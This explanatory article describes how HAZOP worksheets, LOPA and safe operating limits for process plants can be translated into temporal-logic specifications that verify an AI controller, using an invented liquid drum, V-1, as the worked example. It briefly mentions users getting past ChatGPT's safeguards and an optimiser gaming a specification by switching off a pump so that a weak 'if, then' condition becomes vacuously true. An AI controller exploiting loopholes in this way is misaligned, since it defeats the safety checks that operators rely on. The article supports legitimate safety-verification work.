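# Deriving formal safety specifications for AI controllers from HAZOP studies and safe operating limits

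## What do process plants write down about their hazards, and what would an AI controller need?

Refineries, chemical works, gas terminals and other process plants handle materials that burn, explode or poison, often hot and under pressure. The companies that run them keep written records of what could go wrong at each piece of equipment, how likely it is and what prevents it. A formal safety specification states in a mathematical language what a system must always or never do, precisely enough for software to check whether the system complies. Deriving one from a plant's hazard records means taking the sentences, tables and drawings that engineers made for other engineers and rewriting them as constraints. An AI controller, meaning software that has learned at least part of how to run the plant and chooses valve positions or target values, would then have to obey those constraints.

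### An invented drum

V-1 is a liquid drum, invented along with its figures to illustrate the records. Its cross-section is 10 m². Liquid enters through an inlet valve at up to 60 m³/h (1 m³ per minute) and leaves through an outlet. If the outlet is shut and the inlet is fully open, the level rises 0.1 m per minute.

| Level in V-1 | Meaning | Time to the next mark at the fastest rise |
|---|---|---|
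| 1.0 to 2.5 m | normal operation | 5 minutes from 2.5 m |
| 3.0 m | alarm sounds | 10 minutes |
| 4.0 m | trip closes the inlet valve | 5 minutes |
| 4.5 m | safe operating limit | |

The inlet valve takes one minute to close, and any level reading may be wrong by 0.1 m in either direction.

### The documents, from drawing to operating limits

A plant's paperwork starts with the piping and instrumentation diagram, or P&ID, a drawing of the equipment, pipes, instruments and control loops. For V-1, it would show the drum, its inlet valve and outlet, the level instruments, and which instrument acts on which valve. Nearly everyone at a plant uses it, from designers to maintenance crews who need to find the right valve to shut.

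A hazard and operability (HAZOP) study starts from the P&ID. Engineers at the British company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers describe how a team from several disciplines goes through the installation section by section and asks what happens if the process departs from its intended operation. The team forms its questions by joining a guide word to a process variable, as in "more level" or "no flow". Engineers call each pair a deviation, and the team records its causes, consequences and safeguards. For "more level" in V-1, it might list a shut outlet as the cause, an overfilled drum as the consequence, and the alarm and the trip as safeguards. The work is slow and tiring, so Pasman and Rogers pass on the advice to hold only half a day of sessions at a time. Companies tend to repeat the study every five years.

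In the United States, the HAZOP study is a central part of the hazard analysis that the workplace safety regulator requires, and in Europe it supports the risk assessments that the Seveso directives on major accidents require. The findings lead to a list of improvements and feed into risk analysis, but according to Pasman and Rogers they are not used after that. Operators usually know little about what the study of their own plant found, and some have no access to it.

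Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) takes accident scenarios from the HAZOP study and makes order-of-magnitude estimates of how often they would happen. The analyst starts with how often the cause occurs, then multiplies by each independent protection layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when the plant needs it. A layer is independent only if neither the starting cause nor the failure of another safeguard can stop it from working. If a cause occurs once in ten years and the one layer protecting against it fails one time in a hundred, the accident happens about once in a thousand years. Risk specialists use the result to decide whether the plant needs more protection.

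The extra protection is often an automatic trip. The safety requirements specification states what the trip must do, how fast and how reliably, with the reliability graded as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Engineers design and test the trip using this document and the cause-and-effect matrix, a table with trip conditions down one side, shutdown actions along the top, and a mark wherever a condition must lead to an action. V-1 needs only one row, for closing the inlet valve when the level reaches 4.0 m.

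Operators receive the operating limits last, although designers set some of them much earlier, based on vessel strength and material properties. The limits give a range for each important process variable. The outermost value is the safe operating limit, beyond which the company does not consider the plant safe. Many plants also use integrity operating windows to guard against slow damage such as corrosion.

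### The layers of a plant

All these documents are written for a plant with several layers of protection, each a backup for the one before it. The basic process control system runs the plant from minute to minute. In V-1 it would read the level and adjust the flow to keep the level between 1.0 and 2.5 m. If that fails and the level reaches 3.0 m, an alarm alerts an operator, who has ten minutes, when the level is rising at its fastest, to find the cause and act before the trip.

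At 4.0 m the safety instrumented system takes over. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the plant to a safe state. The next layer of protection is relief devices, such as spring-loaded valves that open when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. They need no software or power, but a relief valve responds only to pressure, so it can't detect that a drum is filling up.

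An AI controller would most naturally enter at the bottom of this stack, either replacing the basic process control system or sitting above it and choosing setpoints for the ordinary control loops. It could therefore start the trouble that the other layers exist to stop. There is good reason to constrain the controller itself, even though the safety instrumented system, which the usual standards keep separate from ordinary control, would still be there. A plant that trips whenever its controller makes a poor choice loses production, and each trip is another chance for the protection to fail.

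### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a constraint has to look like. The paper argues that dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing cannot achieve this because testers can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Rather than rely on tests alone, the paper calls for a quantitative guarantee, which needs three components.

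The first component is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The second, a safety specification, describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The third, a verifier, produces auditable evidence that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The verifier needs the world model to check what happens to the liquid in the drum. Without it, the verifier can check only which outputs the controller gives for which inputs, for example that it never commands two particular valves open together.

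The strongest evidence a verifier can provide is a proof that covers every possible input. It may instead provide an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computing. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) bounds the probability of a violation by combining a set of states that the system leaves with at most a known probability and a proof that the specification holds with probability one as long as the system stays inside that set.

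The controller can be developed by any method. It can even be a neural network that nobody understands, provided the verifier can establish that the network or its outputs meet the specification. One practical way to check outputs is to use an action checker, which is software that accepts or rejects each action the controller proposes before it reaches the plant.

A safety proof holds only relative to the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, a controller proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps and an ε of one in a million, the guarantee for a year of operation is only about 59%. The true figure may be far better, since most model errors do not end in an accident. But plants aim to keep serious accidents thousands of years apart,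 and a 59% guarantee for each year can't show that they have achieved this. They would need a much better model or an argument that its errors are harmless.

### Why look to process plants for specifications?

Writing the specification is the hard part in many uses of AI. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, someone has to define harm, and whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with automated controller design, where they call writing safety specifications routine. A typical specification requires the controller to keep a physical system inside a safe region. They rank approaches to specification from level 0 (none at all) to level 7 (everything humans might want, in all contexts), and put hand-written specifications of limited, tractable properties at level 3, which is about where a set of operating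 limits would belong.

Someone still has to decide where the safe region lies, and at a process plant, people who know the equipment have already done much of this work. The operating limits define the region's boundaries. The cause-and-effect matrix and the safety requirements specification set out how the plant must respond and how quickly. LOPA supplies failure probabilities. The HAZOP study lists the disturbances a controller should be able to withstand and records why each safeguard is there.

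The documents are less useful for building the world model. A P&ID shows that a pipe joins a drum to a pump, but contains no equation for how fast the drum's level changes when the pump stops. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, if possible, to err on the side of caution. Engineers would have to derive most of that model from physics, simulators and plant data.

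A person and an optimiser also treat a limit differently. An operator who sees 4.5 m in a table understands that the level should be nowhere near it. Software set to store as much liquid as possible while staying at or below 4.5 m will tend to hold the level at 4.49 m. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The harder a system optimises against a specification, the more accurate the specification needs to be, and existing plant documents were not written with optimisers in mind.

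### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals issued that August, named chemical process operations and the tuning of bioreactors that make vaccines and drugs among the areas it was exploring. ARIA wanted areas where the science is known, the behaviour is predictable, AI is not used because it is unreliable, and existing controllers offer a baseline for comparison. Process plants fit that description well. Teams in the first phase were tasked with drafting models and specifications by hand "or identifying existing ones", and ARIA hoped an operator would be using the result by 2028.

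The programme then had three technical areas: tools for writing models and proofs (TA1), machine learning (TA2) and applications (TA3). It has since changed its plans twice. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled TA2 while choosing a team. General AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated effort. ARIA moved TA2's £18 million to the tools instead.

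The second change matters more for process plants. On a mid-2026 version of its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA announced that it would not go ahead with the planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software acts on physical equipment. TA3 would shift mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA had assumed that developers might keep high-risk models from open release. It said AI progress had disproved this assumption, making secure software more urgent. First-round projects could run to their planned end, and a few might be extended.

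Under Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, applications are now TA2, with cybersecurity as the initial focus. Industrial process control remains in an appendix of possible domains, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. As of November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed a call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, but no open call for plant control.

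Some of the earlier work continues. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* gives the number of teams in the old TA3 as nine. Fortune's *Can AI be used to control safety critical systems?* (2025) included biopharmaceutical manufacturing among the programme's targets for new control algorithms. The project most likely to involve manufacturing is a collaboration with the drug maker AstraZeneca. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists it as active until 30 November 2027 but gives only its dates and funding. Another project, led by the start-up HASH, deals with pharmaceutical supply chains rather than the control of equipment such as reactors and drums. ARIA reports that the HASH team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes.

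### Writing "always" and "eventually"

In the thesis, Ammann expects the forms of specification to include probabilistic temporal-logic claims. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time. Ordinary logic can express "the level is at most 4.5 m", and temporal logic can also express when that has to be true. The operator G, for "globally", means always, so G p holds if p is true now and at every later moment. The operator F means eventually, and it becomes useful for machinery when it has a time limit. For example, F≤1min p holds if p is true at some moment within the next minute.

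Let L be the true level in V-1 in metres and M the level that the instrument shows. The safe operating limit becomes

G (L ≤ 4.5)

and the trip becomes

G (M ≥ 4.0 → F≤1min (inlet valve closed))

where the arrow means "if, then". In words: at every moment, if the reading is 4.0 m or more, the inlet valve will be closed at some point within a minute. Formal languages are literal, and a valve that closed and sprang open again a second later would satisfy this formula until the minute ran out on the next high reading. A careful version would add that the valve stays closed until someone resets the trip.

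The first formula concerns the liquid, which no controller observes directly, and the second concerns an instrument and a valve. A world model connects them. The one for V-1 contains only two assumptions, that the level rises by at most 0.1 m per minute and that M differs from L by at most 0.1 m. Suppose the drum starts at a normal level, the outlet shuts and the inlet stays fully open. When the reading reaches 4.0 m, the true level is at most 4.1 m. It rises by at most another 0.1 m in the minute the valve takes to close, so it stops at or below 4.2 m. If the trip meets the careful version of its formula, the drum stays at least 0.3 m below its safe operating limit.

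This is a complete proof of safety, short enough to do on paper, and most of its premises come directly from the plant's documents. It also requires that the level instrument has not stuck and that no second pipe feeds the drum, but neither formula includes these conditions.

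## How does a row of a HAZOP study become a formal constraint?

A HAZOP team fills in a worksheet, often with one row for each cause of a deviation. Suppose V-1's outlet leads to a pump. If the pump stops, liquid can't leave the drum, just as if someone had shut the outlet. The row might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | More level |
| Cause | Outlet pump stops |
| Consequence | Drum overfills and releases liquid; possible damage to nearby equipment |
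| Severity | 4 out of 5 |
| Safeguards | High-level alarm; high-level trip |
| Recommendation | Consider a second level instrument |

The row contains no numbers apart from the severity rank, so someone has to find the required values in other documents before any of it can become a formula. The columns also translate into different kinds of statement.

### The row, column by column

The deviation supplies only the variable. "More level" means more than the designers intended, so 2.6 m already counts, although it does no harm.

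The consequence in the row is the state to forbid. The team wrote "overfills", and the safe operating limit for the level is 4.5 m, so the constraint is again G (L ≤ 4.5), where L is the true level. This is slightly stricter than forbidding an overflow, because a safe operating limit is normally below the level at which liquid escapes.

A safeguard in a HAZOP row becomes a constraint that requires a response within a set time. For the trip, this is the earlier formula G (M ≥ 4.0 → F≤1min (inlet valve closed)), which requires the inlet valve to be closed within one minute whenever the reading M is at least 4.0 m. The 4.0 m threshold comes from the cause-and-effect matrix, and the one-minute limit comes from the safety requirements specification.

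The alarm is harder to translate because it affects the level only if an operator acts on it. The formula G (M ≥ 3.0 → alarm sounds) covers only the equipment. The operator has ten minutes to respond, or eight if the reading is 0.1 m too low at the alarm and 0.1 m too high at the trip. A verifier cannot prove that someone will respond in eight minutes, so the translator must either assume it or leave the alarm out of the proof. The alarm can be left out for V-1 because the trip alone stops the level at or below 4.2 m.

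The cause becomes part of the world model, which describes the drum's surroundings. In this row the cause is that the pump stops, which the controller isn't expected to prevent, so the model has to let the outflow drop to zero at any moment and stay there. The model also needs bounds on what else can happen, for example that the inflow never exceeds 60 m³/h. This figure also has to come from outside the row, in this case from the size of the inlet valve.

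### Why the limit needs assumptions

Together, the columns give a statement of the form "if the surroundings behave like this, the drum stays safe", which engineers call an assume-guarantee statement. For V-1 with a working trip, starting from a normal level, it is

G (all inflow passes the inlet valve ∧ inflow ≤ 60 m³/h ∧ |M − L| ≤ 0.1) → G (L ≤ 4.5)

where ∧ means "and".

Without the left-hand side, no controller or trip could satisfy the constraint. If a second pipe also delivers 60 m³/h and the trip can't shut it, the level rises 0.2 m per minute. When the reading reaches 4.0 m, the true level may be 4.1 m, and it may be 4.3 m by the time the inlet valve has closed. The second pipe keeps adding 0.1 m per minute, so the drum can reach its limit three minutes after the trip activates and then pass it, even though the trip has satisfied its own formula.

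An engineer could instead build the assumptions into the world model and keep the limit alone as the specification. The proof would be the same, but the people who know the drum would be less likely to notice what the proof depends on. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (2015) starts with such assumptions. Analysts determine the system's outermost boundary and what crosses it before they express hazards in temporal logic.

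Assumptions can weaken a specification, because an "if, then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. Suppose an engineer completes a difficult proof by assuming that the outlet pump always runs, but the AI controller can switch the pump off. The controller could then satisfy the specification by stopping the pump and overfilling the drum. Assumptions should therefore cover only things that the controller can't influence. As written, the specification also limits the level only if the left-hand side holds forever, so a faulty reading next year would allow an overfill today. A better version requires the level to stay within its limit for as long as the assumptions have held so far.

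Missing assumptions are common. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised 146 requirements from the hazard analysis of a robot that helps people to dress, then used software to look for sets of requirements that no robot could satisfy. The software found such sets in four of the six categories, mostly because nobody had specified the state in which the robot starts.

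The V-1 row also doesn't specify what the AI controller must guarantee. It lists an alarm and a trip as safeguards, so a literal translation produces requirements for them and none for the controller. Engineers have to decide the controller's requirements separately. They might require it to detect that the pump has stopped and keep the reading below 4.0 m by itself, so that the trip never has to activate.

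### What the row leaves out

The consequence column contains the phrase "possible damage". A formula can forbid a state or bound its probability, and the translator has to choose. Chakraborty and colleagues had to interpret many such phrases. They turned "timely" into five time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" into a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers came from an expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. The team spent about ten hours over ten weeks clarifying the requirements with this expert. That is not much time for 146 requirements, but it depended on having someone available who knew the robot. When a plant translates a HAZOP study that is several years old, half the people who did the study may have left.

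If every row becomes a formula that must always hold, the severity ranks are lost. This matters only when two rows conflict. For example, closing V-1's inlet valve might back liquid up into the vessel that feeds it, and the row for that vessel might require the valve to stay open. A verifier can report that the two formulas are incompatible, but the severity ranks are the best evidence in the worksheet of which should take priority. A translator should keep them, for instance by ranking the formulas.

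The worksheet omits much of the team's reasoning. The engineers may have discussed a second pipe into V-1 and dismissed it because someone keeps its valve locked. If they didn't write this down, the translator can't distinguish it from a cause that nobody considered, and the proof will depend on an undocumented lock. The success of a HAZOP study also depends greatly on the analyst's ability, on how the team members interact and on which system parameters they choose to examine, as *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes.

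The recommendation is the easiest entry to mishandle. If the translator treats "consider a second level instrument" as a safeguard, the proof will rely on equipment that may not exist. But dropping the recommendation loses a warning, since the team presumably made it because they doubted the first instrument, and the assumption that M stays within 0.1 m of L depends entirely on that instrument. An open recommendation is best recorded next to the assumption it casts doubt on.

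### Earlier attempts to join hazard analysis and logic

People have been trying to connect hazard studies with formal methods for more than thirty years, and few of them started from a finished worksheet. Saeed (1990), in *A Framework for the Requirements Analysis of Safety-Critical Computing Systems*, a doctoral thesis on computers that control industrial processes, argued that analysts must describe the requirements and the properties of the environment in one formal framework. Saeed's working example was a reaction vessel. The analyst first identifies the possible disasters and the hazards that could lead to them, then describes the physical process, and only afterwards specifies the safety controller. A separate specification covers the system's mission, meaning the job it is there to do. The separation of environment and controller is close to the assume-guarantee form. The method includes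 a "complete hazard assumption", and no formalism can establish that the analysts have found every hazard. (What they tend to miss is a subject for a later section.)

Fencott and Hebbron (1995), in *The application of HAZOP studies to integrated requirements models for control systems*, worked in the opposite direction by applying HAZOP to a model of the requirements. Their model combined a Ward and Mellor diagram, which shows how data and control signals flow through a system, with the Calculus of Communicating Systems, an algebra for processes that exchange messages. The case was a small one from industry. Deciding what a guide word means for a signal took judgement, since "more" is obvious for a level but much less so for a message. They found that the interpretation of the model significantly affected which meaningful deviations a team could produce.

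The research tool YAP comes closer to automating the route from hazard list to controller. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) demonstrates the tool on a factory cell where a robot arm and a welder work near a person. The analyst makes a hazard list, for example with a HAZOP study, and rewrites each entry as a "risk factor" that can be inactive, active, mitigated or, at worst, a mishap. In one factor, the person's arm and the robot are at the shared workbench at the same time. A light barrier and the robot's position show when this happens. A monitored stop and a signal to leave the bench mitigate the risk, and work resumes when the arm has gone.

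The condition for resuming does not come from the V-1 row, which records that the trip closes the inlet but not when the valve may reopen. Without such a condition, a controller could reopen the valve at a reading of 3.99 m.

YAP translates the risk factors into part of a probabilistic model of the cell and a list of properties to check. Another program, PRISM, then searches the model for the best controller, such as one that maximises production while keeping accumulated risk below a chosen level. The analyst still has to build the model of the cell and supply the numbers. In the example, a person who isn't allowed into the cell decides to enter 20% of the time, and a range detector misses 5% of entries. The analyst also scores each possible mitigation for disruption, nuisance and effort. The result is an abstract list of decisions that engineers still need to turn into working code. Gleirscher's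 diagram of the workflow ends with an application that is safe only "wrt. Hazard List".

Gleirscher also explains why a safety property that simply forbids a hazard often has to be replaced. People will sometimes come too close to the weld spot, however good the controller is, so a formula that forbids this will eventually be violated. Gleirscher replaces it with two properties: the controller responds to every detected danger in finite time, and the probability that the danger leads to harm stays below a bound. Similarly, a specification can't forbid V-1's pump to stop, but it can require a response and limit how often the drum overfills.

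### Starting from commands

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. An STPA analyst lists the commands a controller can give and asks when giving or withholding each one would be dangerous, and whether it could come too early or too late. The result already describes what a controller does, so it is easier to turn into a constraint on an AI controller's actions than a HAZOP row is, since a HAZOP team asks what happens if, for example, the level is too high.

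In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas breaks each dangerous command into four parts: the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context. For V-1, a dangerous command might be "the AI controller / opens the inlet valve / gives / while the reading is 4.0 m or more". Software can list every combination of conditions in a table and, once engineers have marked the dangerous ones, generate the formal requirements. In Thomas's example of train doors, the generated rule requires the doors to open if the train has stopped at a platform, in an emergency, or with the doors closing on someone.

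The engineers' marks contain most of the judgement. In the train table, they mark opening the doors of a moving train as dangerous even in an emergency. A footnote explains that this reflects a design decision that passengers should escape to other cars while the train stops. Without the footnote, the mark would look like a fact about trains.

Thomas's nuclear example concerns a valve that shuts off the steam leaving a steam generator. Four conditions with two values each produce 16 combinations, and a tool needs only three rules to determine whether leaving the valve open is dangerous in each. In seven of the combinations, a pipe or tube has ruptured and the other cooling systems are inadequate. Leaving the valve open may then spread contamination, while closing it cuts off the only cooling that still works. The tool detects this conflict, but engineers have to resolve it. Thomas suggests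 that leaving the valve open for limited cooling may be best until operators find a solution.

Turning "too late" into logic has proved surprisingly easy to get wrong. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2015) proposed checking software against STPA's requirements through testing and model checking, in which a program explores every behaviour of a model and returns a counterexample if one breaks a rule. In 2016 Abdulkhaleq and Wagner published formulas for several types of unsafe command. Let c mean that the dangerous context holds and a that the controller sends the command. Their formula against sending it too late was

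G ((c → a) ∧ ¬(c U a))

where ¬ means "not" and c U a means that c holds until a does. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, show that this formula comes out false even when the command arrives exactly on time. If the context ever arises, the first half requires the command, and sending it makes the second half false. For V-1, the only way to satisfy the formula would be for the reading never to reach 4.0 m. Their replacement looks only at the moment when the context begins:

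(c → a) ∧ G (¬c → X (c → a))

where X means "at the next step". If the context is absent now and present at the next step, the command must be there at that step too. The part before G covers a context that is present from the start.

Petzold and von Hanxleden also point out that "not providing the command is dangerous" can mean that the controller must send the command at every step while the context lasts, or only once before the context ends. For V-1, a close command sent after the drum has been overflowing for an hour would satisfy the second, weaker reading, so the "too late" formula is needed as well. Both formulas cover only the command, so the valve's one-minute closing time has to come from another source.

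The test case for the rules was an adaptive cruise control system, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Software generated a four-state model of the controller that satisfied all the formulas. Developers still had to add the initial speed, the calculation of the time gap between the vehicles, and how the speed responds to commands.

Al-Shareefi, Lisitsa and Dixon, in *Abstract State Machines and System Theoretic Process Analysis for Safety-Critical Systems*, found the same fault in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's "too late" formula, and another in their "too early" formula. For their own case, an insulin pump, an expert judged which combinations of conditions made it dangerous to give or withhold each command, and they merged the results into one rule per command. Under each rule, the controller gives the command at the next step if and only if one of the contexts listed in the rule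 holds now. Checking a model of the pump against these rules revealed two errors inherited from an earlier specification. The pump gave no warning when its insulin ran low, and it would accept a manual dose of five units with only four left.

The single "if and only if" formula rules out both early and late commands, but it is stricter than safety requires. It forbids an early alarm, which the expert had judged to be a nuisance rather than a hazard. A similar rule for V-1 would stop the controller from closing the inlet at any reading below 4.0 m, even though closing it early is often the safest action.

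### Restricted English

Few process engineers read temporal logic, so they can't easily check whether a formula matches what they meant. Requirement templates help by pairing an English sentence containing blanks with a formula containing the same blanks. The engineer fills in and reviews the sentence, and software produces the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that structured phrases translate reliably, while free text remains a significant challenge. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), for example, the language model GPT-4o treated "unless" in an aerospace requirement as a simple "not", although the word meant "until".

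In *Controlled natural language requirements*, Tommila and Pakonen describe requirement templates they developed for nuclear plant control systems at VTT, Finland's technical research centre. An experimental editor guided users through 52 of the templates. They found that most functional requirements fit one of three types: a state is always true, a state is never true, or one state eventually leads to another. Their example is a tank much like V-1, in which a level above 85 cm triggers a "flush" command. The sentence "Condition (FLUSH) is false before condition (LEVEL_T10 > 85)" becomes a formula that rules out flushing before the level has exceeded 85 cm.

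Another sentence from the example shows how a template can lose information. The original requirement is that the flush command comes ten seconds after the level exceeds 85 cm. In the restricted version, the high level "leads eventually" to the command, provided that nobody is pressing the manual reset. The translation adds an exception that the engineer left out, but it drops the ten-second timing. This would be dangerous for V-1's trip, because "eventually" sets no deadline for closing the valve. Exact times were awkward to express in the templates, and one workaround was to add a counter to the model and write the formula about the counter. Long sequences of events needed more templates than anyone could write.

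Formalising also reveals what engineers thought too obvious to write down. Tommila and Pakonen observe that written requirements tend to describe what a system should do and often omit what it must never do. When a model checker returns a counterexample, the cause is often an exception that the formula leaves out, such as a manual override or maintenance work. Sometimes the exception is also missing from the source documents, and the engineers have to correct those.

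Chakraborty and colleagues used a newer tool of this kind, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which does allow time limits. In FRET's language, V-1's trip could be written as "Upon high_level Trip shall within 60 seconds satisfy inlet_closed". The user has to deal with timing explicitly, but a careless choice can still cause problems. In the dressing project, 44 of the final 117 requirements use the word "immediately", which in FRET means at the same time step as the trigger. A valve that takes a minute to close could not meet such a requirement with one-second time steps.

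The number of requirements fell from 146 to 117 because many turned out to be the same once formalised. Some source entries also contained several duties and had to be split. One entry, which recommended tracking the user, warning them at a boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop, became three requirements, all of which the robot must meet. Merging can also lose meaning. Two entries ended up with the same formula, although one was about listening for the user's speech and the other about stopping the robot's own audio when the user speaks. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the links from each formula to all the hazards behind it. In V-1, a stopped pump and a blocked outlet pipe would both lead to the formula that requires the inlet to close. An engineer who fits a more reliable pump and wants to relax the trip needs to see that it also protects against a blocked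 pipe.

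## How do operating limits become constraints a controller can obey?

A plant's operating limits provide many of the numbers that a HAZOP row lacks. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) rule 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), covers any process that contains more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical. It requires the employer to record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of going outside them. The operating procedures must also give the steps to correct or avoid a deviation.

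The limits are easy to translate. If x is the variable, the constraint is G (lower limit ≤ x ≤ upper limit). The corrective steps become formulas that require a response, like the one for V-1's trip. The consequences are less useful because OSHA's guidance asks only for a qualitative estimate of them. Such an estimate may not distinguish a brief excursion from a long one.

The rule doesn't account for how fast each variable can change or how long a correction takes to work. The controller needs both figures, because even when a plant is within all its limits, it may be too late to stop it from violating one.

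### Stopping in time

Suppose an AI controller runs V-1, acts once every 5 minutes, and has to keep the level from passing 4.0 m, where the trip closes the inlet valve. The worst moment for the outlet to shut is just after the controller has acted. Five minutes then pass before the controller can respond, and the inlet valve takes another minute to close. At 0.1 m per minute, the level rises 0.6 m in that time. The reading may also be 0.1 m too low. The last indicated level from which the controller can be sure of stopping in time is therefore

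4.0 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 3.3 m

If the reading is above 3.3 m when the controller's turn comes, it has to start closing the valve immediately. At a reading of 3.4 m the trip still looks comfortably far away, but the true level may be 3.5 m, and if the controller waits for its next turn the level may reach 4.1 m. The constraint on the controller is

G (controller's turn ∧ M > 3.3 → command inlet valve to close)

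where M is the reading. The calculation treats 4.0 m as a true level. If the trip has its own level instrument and that instrument reads 0.1 m high, the trip activates at a true level of 3.9 m, and a designer who wants to rule this out should use 3.2 m.

More generally, the highest safe reading is

limit − e − r(T + c)

where e is the reading error, r is the fastest rise, T is the control interval and c is the closing time. If the controller acted every minute, the figure would be 3.7 m. At 13 minutes it falls to 2.5 m, the top of V-1's normal range, and an even slower controller would have to give up part of that range. Better training can't recover the lost space. Only a shorter interval, a faster valve, a more accurate instrument or a smaller maximum inflow can.

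Operators of fuel storage tanks already make a similar calculation. API 2350 is the American Petroleum Institute's standard for preventing tank overfills. According to an article by the instrument maker Emerson, it requires owners to either calculate the response time, from the alarm until the flow stops, or accept very conservative levels that may reduce the tank's usable capacity.

Before subtracting a margin, a translator should find out whether the documented limit already includes one. *Safe Operating Limits / Integrity Operating Windows*, a slide deck from the Canadian pipeline company Inter Pipeline, gives two definitions of safe operating limits. The first, from an industry body called the Center for Chemical Process Safety, combines the equipment's design limits with the dynamics of the process. The second, the company's own, is based mostly on the equipment's mechanical design or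 present condition. If V-1's 4.5 m follows the first definition, subtracting the rise again wastes space in the drum. If it follows the second, leaving out the subtraction could cause the drum to overfill.

Some processes have a buffer between the safe limit and the worst consequences, but Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* notes that in many cases harm becomes possible as soon as the process passes the limit.

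### The set of recoverable states

V-1 is simple enough to solve with one subtraction. For a larger plant, engineers can look for the set of all states from which the controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely, despite any disturbance included in the world model. Control theorists call this a robust controlled invariant set, or more plainly, it is a "recoverable set".

The calculation works backwards. It starts with R₀, the set of all states inside the documented limits, and removes every state from which the controller might be forced out by its next turn. Some of the remaining states relied on the ones just removed, so the calculation repeats the test:

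Rₖ₊₁ = {x in Rₖ : some action u keeps f(x, u, d) in Rₖ for every disturbance d}

Here x is the present state and f is the world model, which gives the next state. The model must also check that the plant stays within its limits between turns. When a round removes no states, those that remain form the recoverable set. From any state in this set, at least one available action leads to another state in the set. The controller must choose only such actions, and an action checker can test this by predicting one step ahead.

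If nothing remains, no controller using that equipment can guarantee staying within the limits. Engineers would want to know this before anyone trains one.

The state has to include the inlet valve's position as well as the level. A true level of 3.8 m in V-1 is recoverable if the inlet valve is shut, because no more liquid can enter, but the level could rise to 4.4 m if the valve is open and the controller's next turn is five minutes away. The action also has to satisfy every limit at once. Closing the inlet prevents an overfill, but the outlet pump will eventually empty the drum if it keeps running.

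The computation needed to find the set exactly grows rapidly with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 states and ten give 10²⁰. Engineers therefore often use a smaller set with a simpler shape and prove that the controller can stay inside it. This is safe but forbids some states that are also safe.

### Limits that depend on each other

A table with one row per variable defines a box-shaped operating region, since it allows each variable to take any value in its range regardless of the others. The true safe region often has a different shape.

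For V-1, the safe level depends on the inflow. If the controller has set the inlet valve to half flow, 30 m³/h, and the flow stays there until its next turn, the level can rise only 0.3 m in six minutes. The highest safe reading is then 3.6 m instead of 3.3 m. A table that allows readings up to 3.6 m and inflows up to 60 m³/h is correct about each variable, yet it permits both maximums together, and from there the true level could reach 4.3 m. A table that sets 3.3 m for all flows is safe but wastes 0.3 m of the drum whenever the flow is low. A joint limit avoids both problems:

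M ≤ 3.9 − 0.6 × (inflow / 60)

An optimiser will often push several variables to their limits at once, because that is where profit is highest when it rises with each variable. At these combinations of extremes, the region allowed by separate limits on each variable is also most likely to differ from the true safe region.

Refineries use a joint limit on temperature and hydrogen partial pressure for steel that holds hot hydrogen. Partial pressure is the part of the total pressure that one gas contributes. If half the molecules in a gas at 500 psi are hydrogen, the hydrogen's partial pressure is 250 psi. *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), explains that the industry's Nelson curves set a maximum temperature for each type of steel, which for most steels falls as the partial pressure of hydrogen rises. A controller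 that raises the share of hydrogen can therefore cross the curve while temperature and total pressure stay the same, and separate limits on those two variables would not prevent this.

### Integrity operating windows

The Nelson curves concern damage that may take years to cause a failure. For such slow damage, many plants use integrity operating windows. The American Petroleum Institute (API) describes how to set them in Recommended Practice 584, *Integrity Operating Windows*, whose current edition is from 2021. The 2014 edition, which Inter Pipeline quotes, defines the windows as limits on variables that can affect the equipment if the process stays outside them for a predetermined length of time. This definition includes duration, unlike OSHA's list of limits.

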